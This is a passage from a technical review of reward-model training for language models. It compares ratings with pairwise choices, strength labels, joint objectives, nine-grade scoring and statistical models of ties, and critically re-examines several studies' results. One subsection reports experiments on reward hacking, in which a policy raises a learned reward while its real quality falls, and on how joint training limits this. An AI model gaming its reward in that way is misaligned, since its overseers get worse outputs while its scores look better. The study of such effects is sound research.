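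The team also used the test itself to choose which scores to report. For every training run, they ran RewardBench on the last checkpoint and the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, and reported the highest score. They also tried three learning rates and reported the best. For the regression model with five ratings, they searched a grid of about four million weightings of the five outputs for the one with the best RewardBench score. These choices inflate all the scores, but they inflate an unstable method's scores more because its checkpoints vary more.

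After publication, they learned that 42 of their prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt. When they removed these prompts and retrained the two-stage model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Either the overlap had helped a little, or two nearly identical runs can differ by 0.4 points, which is more than the difference between regression and scaled Bradley–Terry.

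Cleaning the labels had a larger effect than most changes to the loss. Putting back the pairs that annotators disagreed on lowered the two-stage score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using all the annotations instead of the three closest lowered it to 92.3. The total drop of 1.4 points is about as large as regression's lead over plain Bradley–Terry.

These results all come from one base model, whose plain instruction-tuned version already scored 84.0 on RewardBench as a judge. A smaller model may depend more on the labels, and therefore on the choice of loss.

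### Forty smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, once with regression on HelpSteer2 and once with plain Bradley–Terry on the choices. Regression won on 37 of the 40, by 13 points on average over all 40. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, regression scored 83.2 and Bradley–Terry 68.7. Averaged by size, the RewardBench scores are:

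| Parameters | Number of models | Regression | Bradley–Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
| Over 6 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as models get stronger and could vanish at 70 billion parameters, which would explain the near-tie there. They cite Qwen2.5-7B (86.5 against 76.1) and Gemma-2-9B (88.1 against 72.3). But Gemma's 16-point gap is above average, and the largest model, Falcon3-10B, had the largest gap (85.9 against 57.7). The gap is smaller for the smallest models and stays about the same across the rest. It is probably smaller only because models under 3 billion parameters do badly with either method.

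A better explanation is that the Bradley–Terry training mostly failed. Fourteen of the 40 models scored below 60, not far above guessing. On the Chat category, nearly every model trained with regression scored at least 89%, but the Bradley–Terry version of Falcon3-10B scored 53%. A difference between ratings and choices wouldn't explain why a model of this size learned almost nothing about easy pairs from nearly 7,000 comparisons.

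There are several likely causes:

- The Bradley–Terry models had far fewer updates. One pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64 is 106 updates, while two passes through all the rated responses come to about 600.
- The highest learning rate in the search was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Bradley–Terry and 9 × 10⁻⁶ for regression. Small models often need higher rates than a 70-billion-parameter model, whose recipe the study largely followed.
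- The loss was the plain one, which was also behind regression at 70 billion parameters, although only by 1.5 points.
- The regression models got some help from comparisons, since the weights for their five outputs came from the 352 validation pairs.

The last two can't account for 13 points. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry, which is harder to explain by too few updates. Whatever the cause, the instability is a practical reason to favour regression, since a developer with little data and no time for tuning may well get a usable reward model more reliably that way. But the study doesn't show that extra information in the ratings accounts for all 13 points.

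They also infer that regression depends less on the quality of the base model, but their scores suggest the opposite. Across the 40 models, regression scores ranged from 53.9 to 88.1, while Bradley–Terry scores ranged only from 54.5 to 76.1. The Bradley–Terry range may be narrower because training failed, in which case the choice of base model would make little difference.

### Strength labels at 7 to 8 billion parameters

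*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a successor dataset, still uses the scaled loss to train its conventional reward models and cites the earlier result as the reason. No study from 2026 seems to repeat the comparison between ratings and choices on the same text responses. The closest is *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of using strength labels on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and both datasets.

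They object that the margins and multipliers in the existing losses are arbitrary, since nobody knows whether "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". Their alternative learns the boundaries between the labels. Symmetric thresholds divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each label. If ζ is the lower end and ζ′ the upper end of a label's interval, the label has probability

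$$P(\text{label} \mid \Delta) = \sigma(\zeta' - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta - \Delta)$$

Suppose training has put "slightly better" between 0.5 and 1.5, "better" between 1.5 and 3, and "much better" above 3. At a gap of 1, the model gives these labels probabilities of 24%, 26% and 12%, and the remaining 38% goes to a near-tie or a preference for the other response. The probability of "slightly better" is highest at a gap of 1, so that label stops widening the gap there. Under the scaled loss, the same label would keep widening the gap forever, though more slowly than a strong label would. The thresholds give choices a finite target, as ratings do, without fixing the spacing in advance.

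This method averaged 78.5 on RewardBench across the six combinations of model and dataset, compared with 76.8 for the scaled loss and 75.4 for the margin loss. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations, but in only two on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, where the margin loss was slightly ahead on average. These results weaken the earlier case for preferring scaling over margins, which was based on one base model and one benchmark.

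The paper compares its new loss with plain Bradley–Terry only in an error analysis with Llama-3.1-8B. The model trained with the new loss made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench, and the average reward gap on misranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The smaller gap exaggerates the improvement, because the training penalises large thresholds, which shrinks all the rewards. Smaller rewards produce smaller gaps even if the ranking is the same.

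The results for Llama-3.1-8B also bear on the 40-model study, because both used the HelpSteer2 choices:

| Study | Training | Passes | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Plain Bradley–Terry | 1 | 68.7 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Scaled Bradley–Terry | 8 | 75.7 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Margin Bradley–Terry | 8 | 80.2 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Regression | 2 | 83.2 |
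| Afsharrad and colleagues | Learned thresholds | 8 | 84.3 |

The two studies tuned their models separately, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. But the best result from comparisons matches the result from ratings, at about a tenth of the size of the model Wang and colleagues used. This supports their view that strength labels can make up for the lack of ratings, and suggests that the 68.7 result reflects the training more than the choices.

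The differences between the losses that use strength are also uncertain. To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted up to 100% of the strength labels by one step. The RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 on the original labels. They think this shows that the thresholds absorb systematic errors. But scores within this one experiment also varied by almost 4 points, about as much as the new method's lead over the margin loss on the same model and data.

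### Why video came out the other way

In the video study by Liu and colleagues, the other comparison in which the same annotators supplied both kinds of label, plain Bradley–Terry without strength labels beat regression. On the team's own benchmark, excluding ties, Bradley–Terry was about 8 points more accurate at judging the quality of motion (73.5% against 65.6%), but less than 1 point more accurate at judging how well the video matched its prompt. Awkward motion may be easier to notice next to a smoother video than to grade from 1 to 5, while a missing object is obvious in a single video.

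The number of comparisons may also matter. The study had 182,000 pairs from 108,000 videos, so the average video took part in more than three comparisons. A video that wins two of three has a graded record even though each choice was all or nothing. In HelpSteer2, each response has a single opponent, so only the strength label can show how far apart the two are. But Bradley–Terry was also ahead on the study's smaller training sets. If the team formed those by dropping pairs at random, each video would have had fewer opponents, so the number of comparisons can't be the whole explanation. Training on HelpSteer2's prompts would separate the two explanations if each prompt had four or five responses and every response was both rated and compared several times.

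## Can one model learn from ratings and comparisons at once?

Wang and colleagues trained on ratings first and choices afterwards, and the second stage moved the scores far off the rating scale. A developer can avoid this by training on both at once and giving each kind of label its own output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, do so by attaching two linear layers to one language model, whose internal vector for a prompt and a response is f(x, y). One layer, with weights w, turns this vector into a single score, the choice output, which learns from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss. The other layer, with weights W, produces one number per attribute, such as correctness or verbosity, and learns from attribute ratings z through squared error. The total loss is the sum:

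$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w\cdot(f(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-f(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\Big[\big\|W^{\top} f(x,y)-z\big\|^2\Big]$$

The two terms share only f, so the pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. A developer can therefore combine a large set of choices, which are cheap to collect, with a small set of careful ratings. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the rating term from 0.01 to 10, joint training beat separate training for both kinds of output, except that the rating outputs did slightly worse than a ratings-only model at 0.01 and the choice output did slightly worse than a pairs-only model at 10.

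The developer can score a response with the choice output alone, the mean of the rating outputs, or the average of the two. The average combines numbers on different scales, so if the choice output ranges over 30 points, as in the two-stage model, and the ratings over 4, the choice output will determine nearly every comparison.

### From squared error to choice probabilities

To connect the two losses, Zhang and colleagues prove that a reward model with a small squared error also predicts choices well. Let g be the true reward, r the learned one and e = r − g the error. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so for any two responses

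$$\big|\sigma(r_a-r_b)-\sigma(g_a-g_b)\big| \le \tfrac14\,|e_a-e_b|$$

An average absolute value is at most the root of the average square (a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Writing MSE for the mean squared error of the scores,

$$\mathbb{E}\big|\sigma(r_a-r_b)-\sigma(g_a-g_b)\big| \le \tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}-2\,\mathbb{E}[e_a e_b]} \le \tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The last step requires that the errors on the two responses don't tend to have opposite signs, an assumption the paper doesn't state. Without it, the bound is ½√MSE. If scores are typically off by half a point, the predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.18 on average with the assumption and 0.25 without it.

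A model that predicts choices well may still have scores that are useless for applying a threshold. If a model's scores start out exactly right, adding 100 to every score for a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but raises the squared error from zero to 10,000. Even without such a shift, predicting a gap of 10 between two scores when the true gap is 6 changes the choice probability by only about 0.002.

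A small average error doesn't guarantee the right order either, since an error of 0.18 can reverse a pair on which people split 60–40. The bound also assumes that the true reward is in log-odds units, which ratings usually aren't. A model that correctly predicts ratings of 4 and 3 implies a 73% chance of choosing the better response, whatever share of people prefer it.

Two further theorems concern joint training. The first is that the mean of the rating outputs is at least a constant times the choice output, minus another constant. Like the Jensen bound for the per-response classifier, this limits each score from below without determining the order. The second is that joint training lowers the squared error of both outputs, because each additional label adds Fisher information about the shared network. That holds if the same network parameters are right for both tasks, but the argument relies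 on having more labels, so it can't show that combining the losses helps by itself.

### Accuracy

The experiments used pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, with ratings from either UltraFeedback (240,000 responses) or HelpSteer2 (20,000). RewardBench scores with and without the other loss were:

| Base model | Pairs | Ratings | Choice output, pairs only | Choice output, joint | Rating outputs, ratings only | Rating outputs, joint |
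|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped every time, by 3.5 to 9.3 points for the choice output and 4.4 to 13.9 points for the rating outputs. But the models trained on ratings alone were weak. Ahrabian and colleagues found that regression on HelpSteer2 averaged 80.4 for models with more than 6 billion parameters, so the jointly trained Mistral model only reached an ordinary score. Part of the difference may be that the plain mean counts verbosity as much as correctness, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues tuned the weights.

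Results on the benchmark RM-Bench give some indication of what the comparisons add. In its medium-difficulty pairs, both responses have the same style and only one is correct, so their complexity scores should hardly differ. With a model trained only on ratings, the difference in complexity had a variance of 1.29 (on a normalised scale), and the correct response scored only 0.08 higher on helpfulness. Joint training cut the variance to 0.11 and raised the helpfulness gap to 0.43, so stylistic noise had much less influence on the mean.

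#### The 7B model and the 70B model

Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model outperforms a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings, by 89.0 to 88.8. Chance alone could easily produce a 0.2-point difference. The smaller model also had 40,000 additional preference pairs and a gating network, trained on those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, that sets the weight of each attribute for each input.

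The gating network seems to matter most. The same base model with the same data scored 79.9 with a plain mean of the attribute scores, so learned weights added about 9 points. The 70B model's attribute weights were tuned as well. An 8B version using the Skywork-Reward pairs scored 90.4, matching ArmoRM, which was trained on about 29 times as many ratings. Comparisons appear to be an efficient way to learn how much each attribute should count.

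### Using the same ratings twice

All these joint models had more labels than the models they beat. One experiment in the paper's appendix removes this advantage. Zhang and colleagues added up each response's attribute ratings and made the response with the higher total the chosen one. These pairs contain no information that the ratings lacked, so any improvement must come from the objective or the training procedure. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rating outputs scored:

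| Ratings | RewardBench, ratings only | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings only | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 51.3 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.0 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 54.4 |

This is the right experiment, but the ratings-only models did no better than guessing. Something had evidently gone wrong in their training, because models of 3 to 6 billion parameters averaged 77.6 in Ahrabian and colleagues' tests with HelpSteer2 ratings. The improvement was also uneven. On HelpSteer2, the Reasoning score rose from 54.2 to 73.3 while the Chat score fell from 55.8 to 50.7.

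The result suggests that a pairwise loss can partly fix a rating model that has learned almost nothing. A plausible reason is that comparing two ratings of the same prompt cancels the offset from harsh raters. But in the two-stage training by Wang and colleagues, an already good rating model improved with new choices and not with pairs made from ratings. For a well-trained model, the additional labels probably matter more than the pairwise loss.

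### Reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts

A policy hacks a reward model when it earns rising scores while its responses get worse. Zhang and colleagues suspected that hacking would be harder if the network also had to learn attribute ratings. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on the Skywork-Reward pairs, adding HelpSteer2 ratings only for responses that also appeared in those pairs. They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning and for best-of-N, with N up to 405, on prompts from a different source, Unified-Feedback. They measured true quality with a gold reward model trained on Unified-Feedback.

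The choice output of the joint model led to higher gold rewards than any of the alternatives, and the gold reward continued to rise with the model's own score. Averaging in the rating outputs made little difference. One alternative averaged the scores of two separate models, one for choices and one for ratings. This pair used the same labels as the joint model, so missing data can't explain its worse results. In reinforcement learning its gold reward rose steadily, but in best-of-N it did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone because the weak rating model made the average less accurate. Sharing the network avoided that problem and needed only one pass through the language model.

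The advantage is smaller with a stronger base model. When the reward models used Mistral 7B, training against the ordinary Bradley–Terry model showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, although the joint model still led to higher gold rewards. The team also set the KL penalty to zero during reinforcement learning, which makes hacking easier than in normal use.

Joint training also improved accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons. After a Gemma 2B model was trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings, its choice output got 83.2% right on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Bradley–Terry training alone gave 73.4%. On held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, the improvement was smaller, from 72.1% to 76.0%. In this experiment, the joint model had the ratings as extra data, which may explain much of the difference.

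### Learning grades from choices

One output can be enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a single-output model that can learn from choices alone or from choices and coarse ratings together. The language model reads a prompt and one response, then uses its existing number tokens to assign a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. The reward is the average grade, weighted by those probabilities. Qwen-Image's reward models calculate the reward the same way, but they need human grades for training.

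To train on a choice, imagine drawing a grade for each response independently. The model's probability for the annotator's choice is the chance that the chosen response draws the higher grade:

$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_{\text{chosen}}(i)\,\sum_{j<i} p_{\text{rejected}}(j)$$

and the loss is the negative log of this. Suppose the warm answer to the panicking user has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for grades 3, 4 and 5, and the blunt one has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The warm answer wins with probability 0.52, the blunt one wins with probability 0.15, and they draw equal grades with probability 0.33. Equal grades earn no credit, so the loss is −log 0.52, or 0.65. Moving probability from any grade to the next one up for the chosen response never increases the loss, and neither does moving it down for the rejected response.

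#### When this becomes Bradley–Terry

The nine grades are a discrete version of a more general model, in which each response's quality is a continuous random variable. This general model reduces to Bradley–Terry if

- the difference between the two qualities follows a logistic distribution,
- the mean of that distribution is the reward gap Δ,
- its scale is 1.

Such a difference is positive with probability σ(Δ). The derivation is the same as for annotators' biases, except that the noise is now in the response's quality. Because the scale is fixed, responses can differ under Bradley–Terry in average quality but not in how uncertain that quality is.

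The nine-grade model does not have this restriction and can even represent cyclic preferences. Suppose response a gets grades 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, b gets 1, 6 and 8, and c gets 3, 5 and 7. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 5/9. But all three have an average grade of 5, so the cycle disappears when the developer averages the grades to get rewards.

Choices alone don't determine how high the grades should be. If the model is certain that the chosen response deserves a 9 and the rejected one an 8, the loss is zero. It is also zero if the grades are 2 and 1. Any absolute meaning in the grades has to come from elsewhere, such as what the language model already associates with a grade of 8. This seems to work to some extent. On 100 good and 100 bad responses picked by experts, a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on choices generally scored the good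 ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5.

#### Adding coarse ratings

The paper also trains a version on responses labelled good, normal or bad, which correspond to grades 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. For a good response chosen over a bad one, the simplest loss counts only the probability in the right bands:

$$L = -\log\big[P(\text{chosen in 7–9})\;P(\text{rejected in 1–3})\big]$$

This objective splits into a separate classification loss for each response, so it no longer compares them. It also doesn't favor a 9 over a 7 for the chosen response. The paper therefore enlarges the set of grade combinations that count, from a square to a triangle, so that training again pushes the chosen response's grade up and the rejected response's grade down. Pairs without quality labels can still use the ordinary loss, so a developer can label only part of the data.

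#### Results

The models learned from 130,000 pairs, mostly from Skywork-Reward's data and UltraFeedback. The best of them, based on Qwen2.5-32B, averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o and 70.5 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. These models differ in size, data and method, so the comparison is weak evidence about the objective. Replacing only the loss with Bradley–Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered the scores by a modest but consistent 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Some of this difference may come from reusing the number tokens, since a Bradley–Terry model normally has to learn a new final layer.

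A test on role-play conversations with Qwen2.5-7B also includes the margin version of Bradley–Terry. The scores average pairwise accuracy with three measures of how well the model picks the best and worst of 5 to 10 responses:

| Training | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Nine grades, choices only | 64.3 | 68.1 |
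| Nine grades, choices and quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The nine-grade model without quality labels was practically level with margin Bradley–Terry, and adding the labels helped more than replacing the margin loss did.

On the general benchmarks, quality labels had mixed effects. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy on pairs with checkable answers from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the labels, which an AI system assigned and people corrected only lightly. The labels did reduce the calibration error, which is the typical difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2% with the grades sorted into the three bands.

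### Absolute scores from written judgments

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model to score single responses using pairs, but the model writes a judgment before giving a score. During training, it writes several judgments of each response in a pair. A judgment of the chosen response gets a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and a judgment of the rejected response gets one if its score is below the chosen response's average. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded judgments more likely.

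This objective mainly rewards putting the scores in the right order and adds a small bonus for a wide margin. The bonus still matters, since the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training when every correct ordering earned the same reward of 1.3. Like the nine-grade model, PaTaRM gets no information about absolute quality from the pairs, so the level of its scores depends on its written criteria and on what the language model had already learned.

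Jian and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the same data:

| Base model | Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none, used as a judge | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | none, used as a judge | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |

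The Bradley–Terry model scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench but much lower on RM-Bench, where it did no better than the untrained judge. In best-of-8 sampling, PaTaRM usually picked better responses. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM reached a 20.0% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 14.7% for Bradley–Terry. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, both reached 59.9%.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective, because PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning and the Bradley–Terry model does not. This difference may matter a lot. When Jian and colleagues flipped half the labels at random, the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then partly recovered. Labels flipped this way contain no information about which response is better, so the recovery must come from what PaTaRM knew before this stage of training.

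## How should a reward model treat ties?

In the nine-grade model, the warm and the blunt answer to the panicking user draw equal grades a third of the time, and the loss gives no credit for these ties. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow ties, since the two answers' probabilities of winning always add up to one. But annotators often see little difference between two responses. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, in which a user wants to set up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset records the first as the winner, but the difference between their scores averaged 0.003 across ten reward models trained on this dataset.

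A tie can mean that two responses are equally good, as when both give the right answer to a sum. It can also mean that the annotator didn't notice the difference or didn't care. In pooled labels, it can mean that annotators' opposite preferences cancelled out, although none of them was indifferent. The 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs that Wang and colleagues dropped for having no clear direction probably include all three kinds.

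A developer can handle a tied pair in several ways:

- Drop it from the training data.
- Force a choice, by giving annotators no third option.
- Label it one half, which counts it as half a win for each response.
- Model it, with a formula that gives ties their own probability.

Dropping ties is common. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar responses, and that Qwen2's developers sampled several responses and kept only the best and the worst. Annotators had already spent time on many of the pairs that Llama 3's developers discarded.

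### Two formulas with a third outcome

The statisticians Rao and Kupper published the older tie-aware model in 1967. They assume that an annotator's perception isn't sharp enough to detect small differences. The annotator perceives the true reward gap Δ plus some logistic noise. If the perceived gap is above a threshold α, the annotator picks a, and if it is below −α, the annotator picks b. Anything in between is a tie. Then

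$$P(a) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(b) = \sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

and the tie gets the remaining probability, which works out as

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha), \qquad \nu = e^{\alpha}$$

With α = 0 there are no ties, and the model is Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from two requirements instead of a picture of the annotator. The odds of a win over a loss must stay as they are in Bradley–Terry, u(a)/u(b), where u is a response's strength. And the probability of a tie must be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, √(P(a)P(b)). Together, these make the probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie proportional to u(a), u(b) and δ√(u(a)u(b)), where δ sets how common ties are. Dividing all three by √(u(a)u(b)) and writing the strengths as exponentials of rewards gives

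$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\delta}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\delta}$$

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) writes Davidson's tie parameter as δ. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) calls the same parameter ν, but Chen and colleagues use ν for δ/2. When ν = 2, equal responses therefore tie 50% of the time in Edwards's notation and 67% of the time in Chen and colleagues' notation.

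| Parameter | Value without ties | Share of ties between equal responses | Value for 50% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, ν = e^α | 1 | (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) | 3 |
| Davidson, δ | 0 | δ/(2 + δ) | 2 |
| Davidson, ν = δ/2 | 0 | ν/(1 + ν) | 1 |

With both models set to 50% ties between equals, the probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss are as follows:

| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper | Davidson | Wins per loss, Rao–Kupper | Wins per loss, Davidson | Wins per loss, Bradley–Terry |
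|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.143 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.870, 0.114, 0.016 | 0.668, 0.298, 0.033 | 53 | 20 | 20 |

Only Davidson's model keeps the win-to-loss ratio of Bradley–Terry, which is e^Δ. Under Rao–Kupper the ratio is

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\Delta}\,\frac{1+\nu e^{\Delta}}{\nu+e^{\Delta}}$$

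so for positive gaps it exceeds e^Δ by a factor that rises from 1 towards ν.

The effect of dropping ties depends on which model annotators follow. If they follow Davidson's model, the remaining pairs follow Bradley–Terry exactly, as Firth and colleagues point out, and the developer only ends up with a smaller dataset. If they follow Rao–Kupper, the better response wins too many of the remaining pairs. At a true gap of 1, response a wins 81% of them, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model would give a gap of 1.47.

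### What a tied pair does to the gradient

The loss is again the negative log of the probability of the observed label. For Rao–Kupper, with Δ as the first response's reward minus the second's and the first response winning whenever there is a winner,

$$L_{\text{win}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)-\log(\nu^2-1)$$

The loss for a win is the margin loss from Llama 2, with α as a fixed margin. For Davidson,

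$$L_{\text{win}} = \log\big(1+e^{-\Delta}+\delta e^{-\Delta/2}\big), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = \log\big(e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\delta\big)-\log\delta$$

The one-half label keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and splits it evenly between the two possible winners:

$$L_{\text{half}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

All three losses for a tie are lowest when the two rewards are equal. A tied pair therefore has a finite target, unlike a pair with a winner. The next table shows how strongly one pair pushes the gap up (positive) or down (negative), at the settings that give 50% ties between equals:

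| Reward gap | Win, Bradley–Terry | Win, Rao–Kupper | Win, Davidson | Tie, one-half label | Tie, Rao–Kupper | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

When two rewards differ by 3, a tie under Rao–Kupper pulls them together almost as strongly as a loss for the higher-reward response would under Bradley–Terry. The pull is weaker under Davidson's model, which still gives a tie a 30% probability at that gap.

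### What it costs to force a choice

Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that leaving out the tie option biases the rewards. They assume that annotators follow Rao–Kupper and that somebody who would have declared a tie, but has to choose, picks a response at random. Half the ties then turn into wins for a and half into wins for b. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns the gap

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}$$

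where Δ is the true one. The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the gap shrinks. With ν = 3, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77 and a gap of 3 becomes 2.54. The shrinkage can never exceed log((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.51 for ν = 3 and 0.96 for ν = 5.

The responses keep the same order, so best-of-N sampling is unaffected. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, a smaller β makes up for most of the shrinkage but not all, because small gaps shrink by 25% and a gap of 3 by only 15%.

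Assuming that annotators break ties at random is also strange under Rao–Kupper, because in that model an annotator who reports a tie still perceives a small gap. If annotators who are forced to choose pick whichever response seems slightly better, a wins with probability σ(Δ), exactly as in Bradley–Terry, and there is no bias. Real annotators probably fall somewhere between these two behaviors. HelpSteer2's annotators often agreed on a winner between responses they had rated equally helpful, so their choices weren't all random.

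Liu and colleagues first tested the tie-aware loss in a simulation with a known reward, where the simulated annotators broke ties by tossing a coin. The average error in the reward gap was lower with this loss than with the Bradley–Terry loss, by 0.021 for ν = 2, 0.024 for ν = 5 and 0.035 for ν = 10. These improvements are small, given that responses with equal rewards tie 82% of the time at ν = 10.

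They also propose a correction for datasets without tie labels. During training, it takes the model's current gap, solves the formula above for the "true" gap, and puts that larger number into the Bradley–Terry loss. As written, this seems to adjust the gap in the wrong direction. The loss is lowest when the number inside it matches the shrunken gap in the data, so the model's own gap ends up even smaller. With ν = 3 and a true gap of 1, the model would learn a gap of 0.58, compared with 0.77 without the correction. Applying the formula forwards, from the model's gap to the shrunken one, would recover the true gap.

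The correction nevertheless improved the results of direct preference optimization (DPO). With a 160-million-parameter model, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53% to 60% at ν = 5. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 56% of decisive comparisons against ordinary DPO with Llama 3 70B as the judge, and 54% with Qwen2 72B. The correction doesn't change which of two responses should ideally rank higher, so the gain in accuracy presumably comes from its effect on training. The 53% baseline left a lot of room for such an effect.

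For the test with actual ties, Liu and colleagues used Llama and Qwen to relabel the Anthropic data. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as equally good and Qwen labelled 3,553. Liu and colleagues then trained on subsets with various shares of tied pairs, comparing DPO with the Rao–Kupper loss to DPO that kept the original winner in each tied pair. The tie-aware version's win rate rose with the share of ties and was highest when every pair was a tie. In that case, the loss only trains the model to keep the two rewards in each pair equal, which should do little to move it away from the starting model. The result therefore suggests that training on arbitrary winners is worse than hardly training at all, but it doesn't show that modelling ties is better than dropping them or labelling them one half.

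### The one-half label is already a model of ties

Chess players have counted a draw as half a win for a long time, and Elo's rating algorithm does the same. It seems to have no model of draws behind it, since the formula gives only an expected score. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, prove that it does have one. With g as the difference in ratings, counting draws as one half is maximum likelihood for

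$$P(a)=\sigma(g)^2, \qquad P(b)=\sigma(-g)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie})=2\,\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)$$

This is like taking two independent Bradley–Terry votes on each comparison and calling it a tie if the votes disagree. Two responses with equal rewards then tie half the time.

This is Davidson's model with δ = 2, which makes the denominator e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2 a perfect square and turns Davidson's probabilities into the ones above with g = Δ/2. Apart from a constant, Davidson's loss at a gap of Δ is twice the one-half-label loss at a gap of Δ/2. Labelling ties one half therefore gives the same reward model as using Davidson's likelihood with δ = 2, except that all the gaps are half as large. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, halving β removes this difference.

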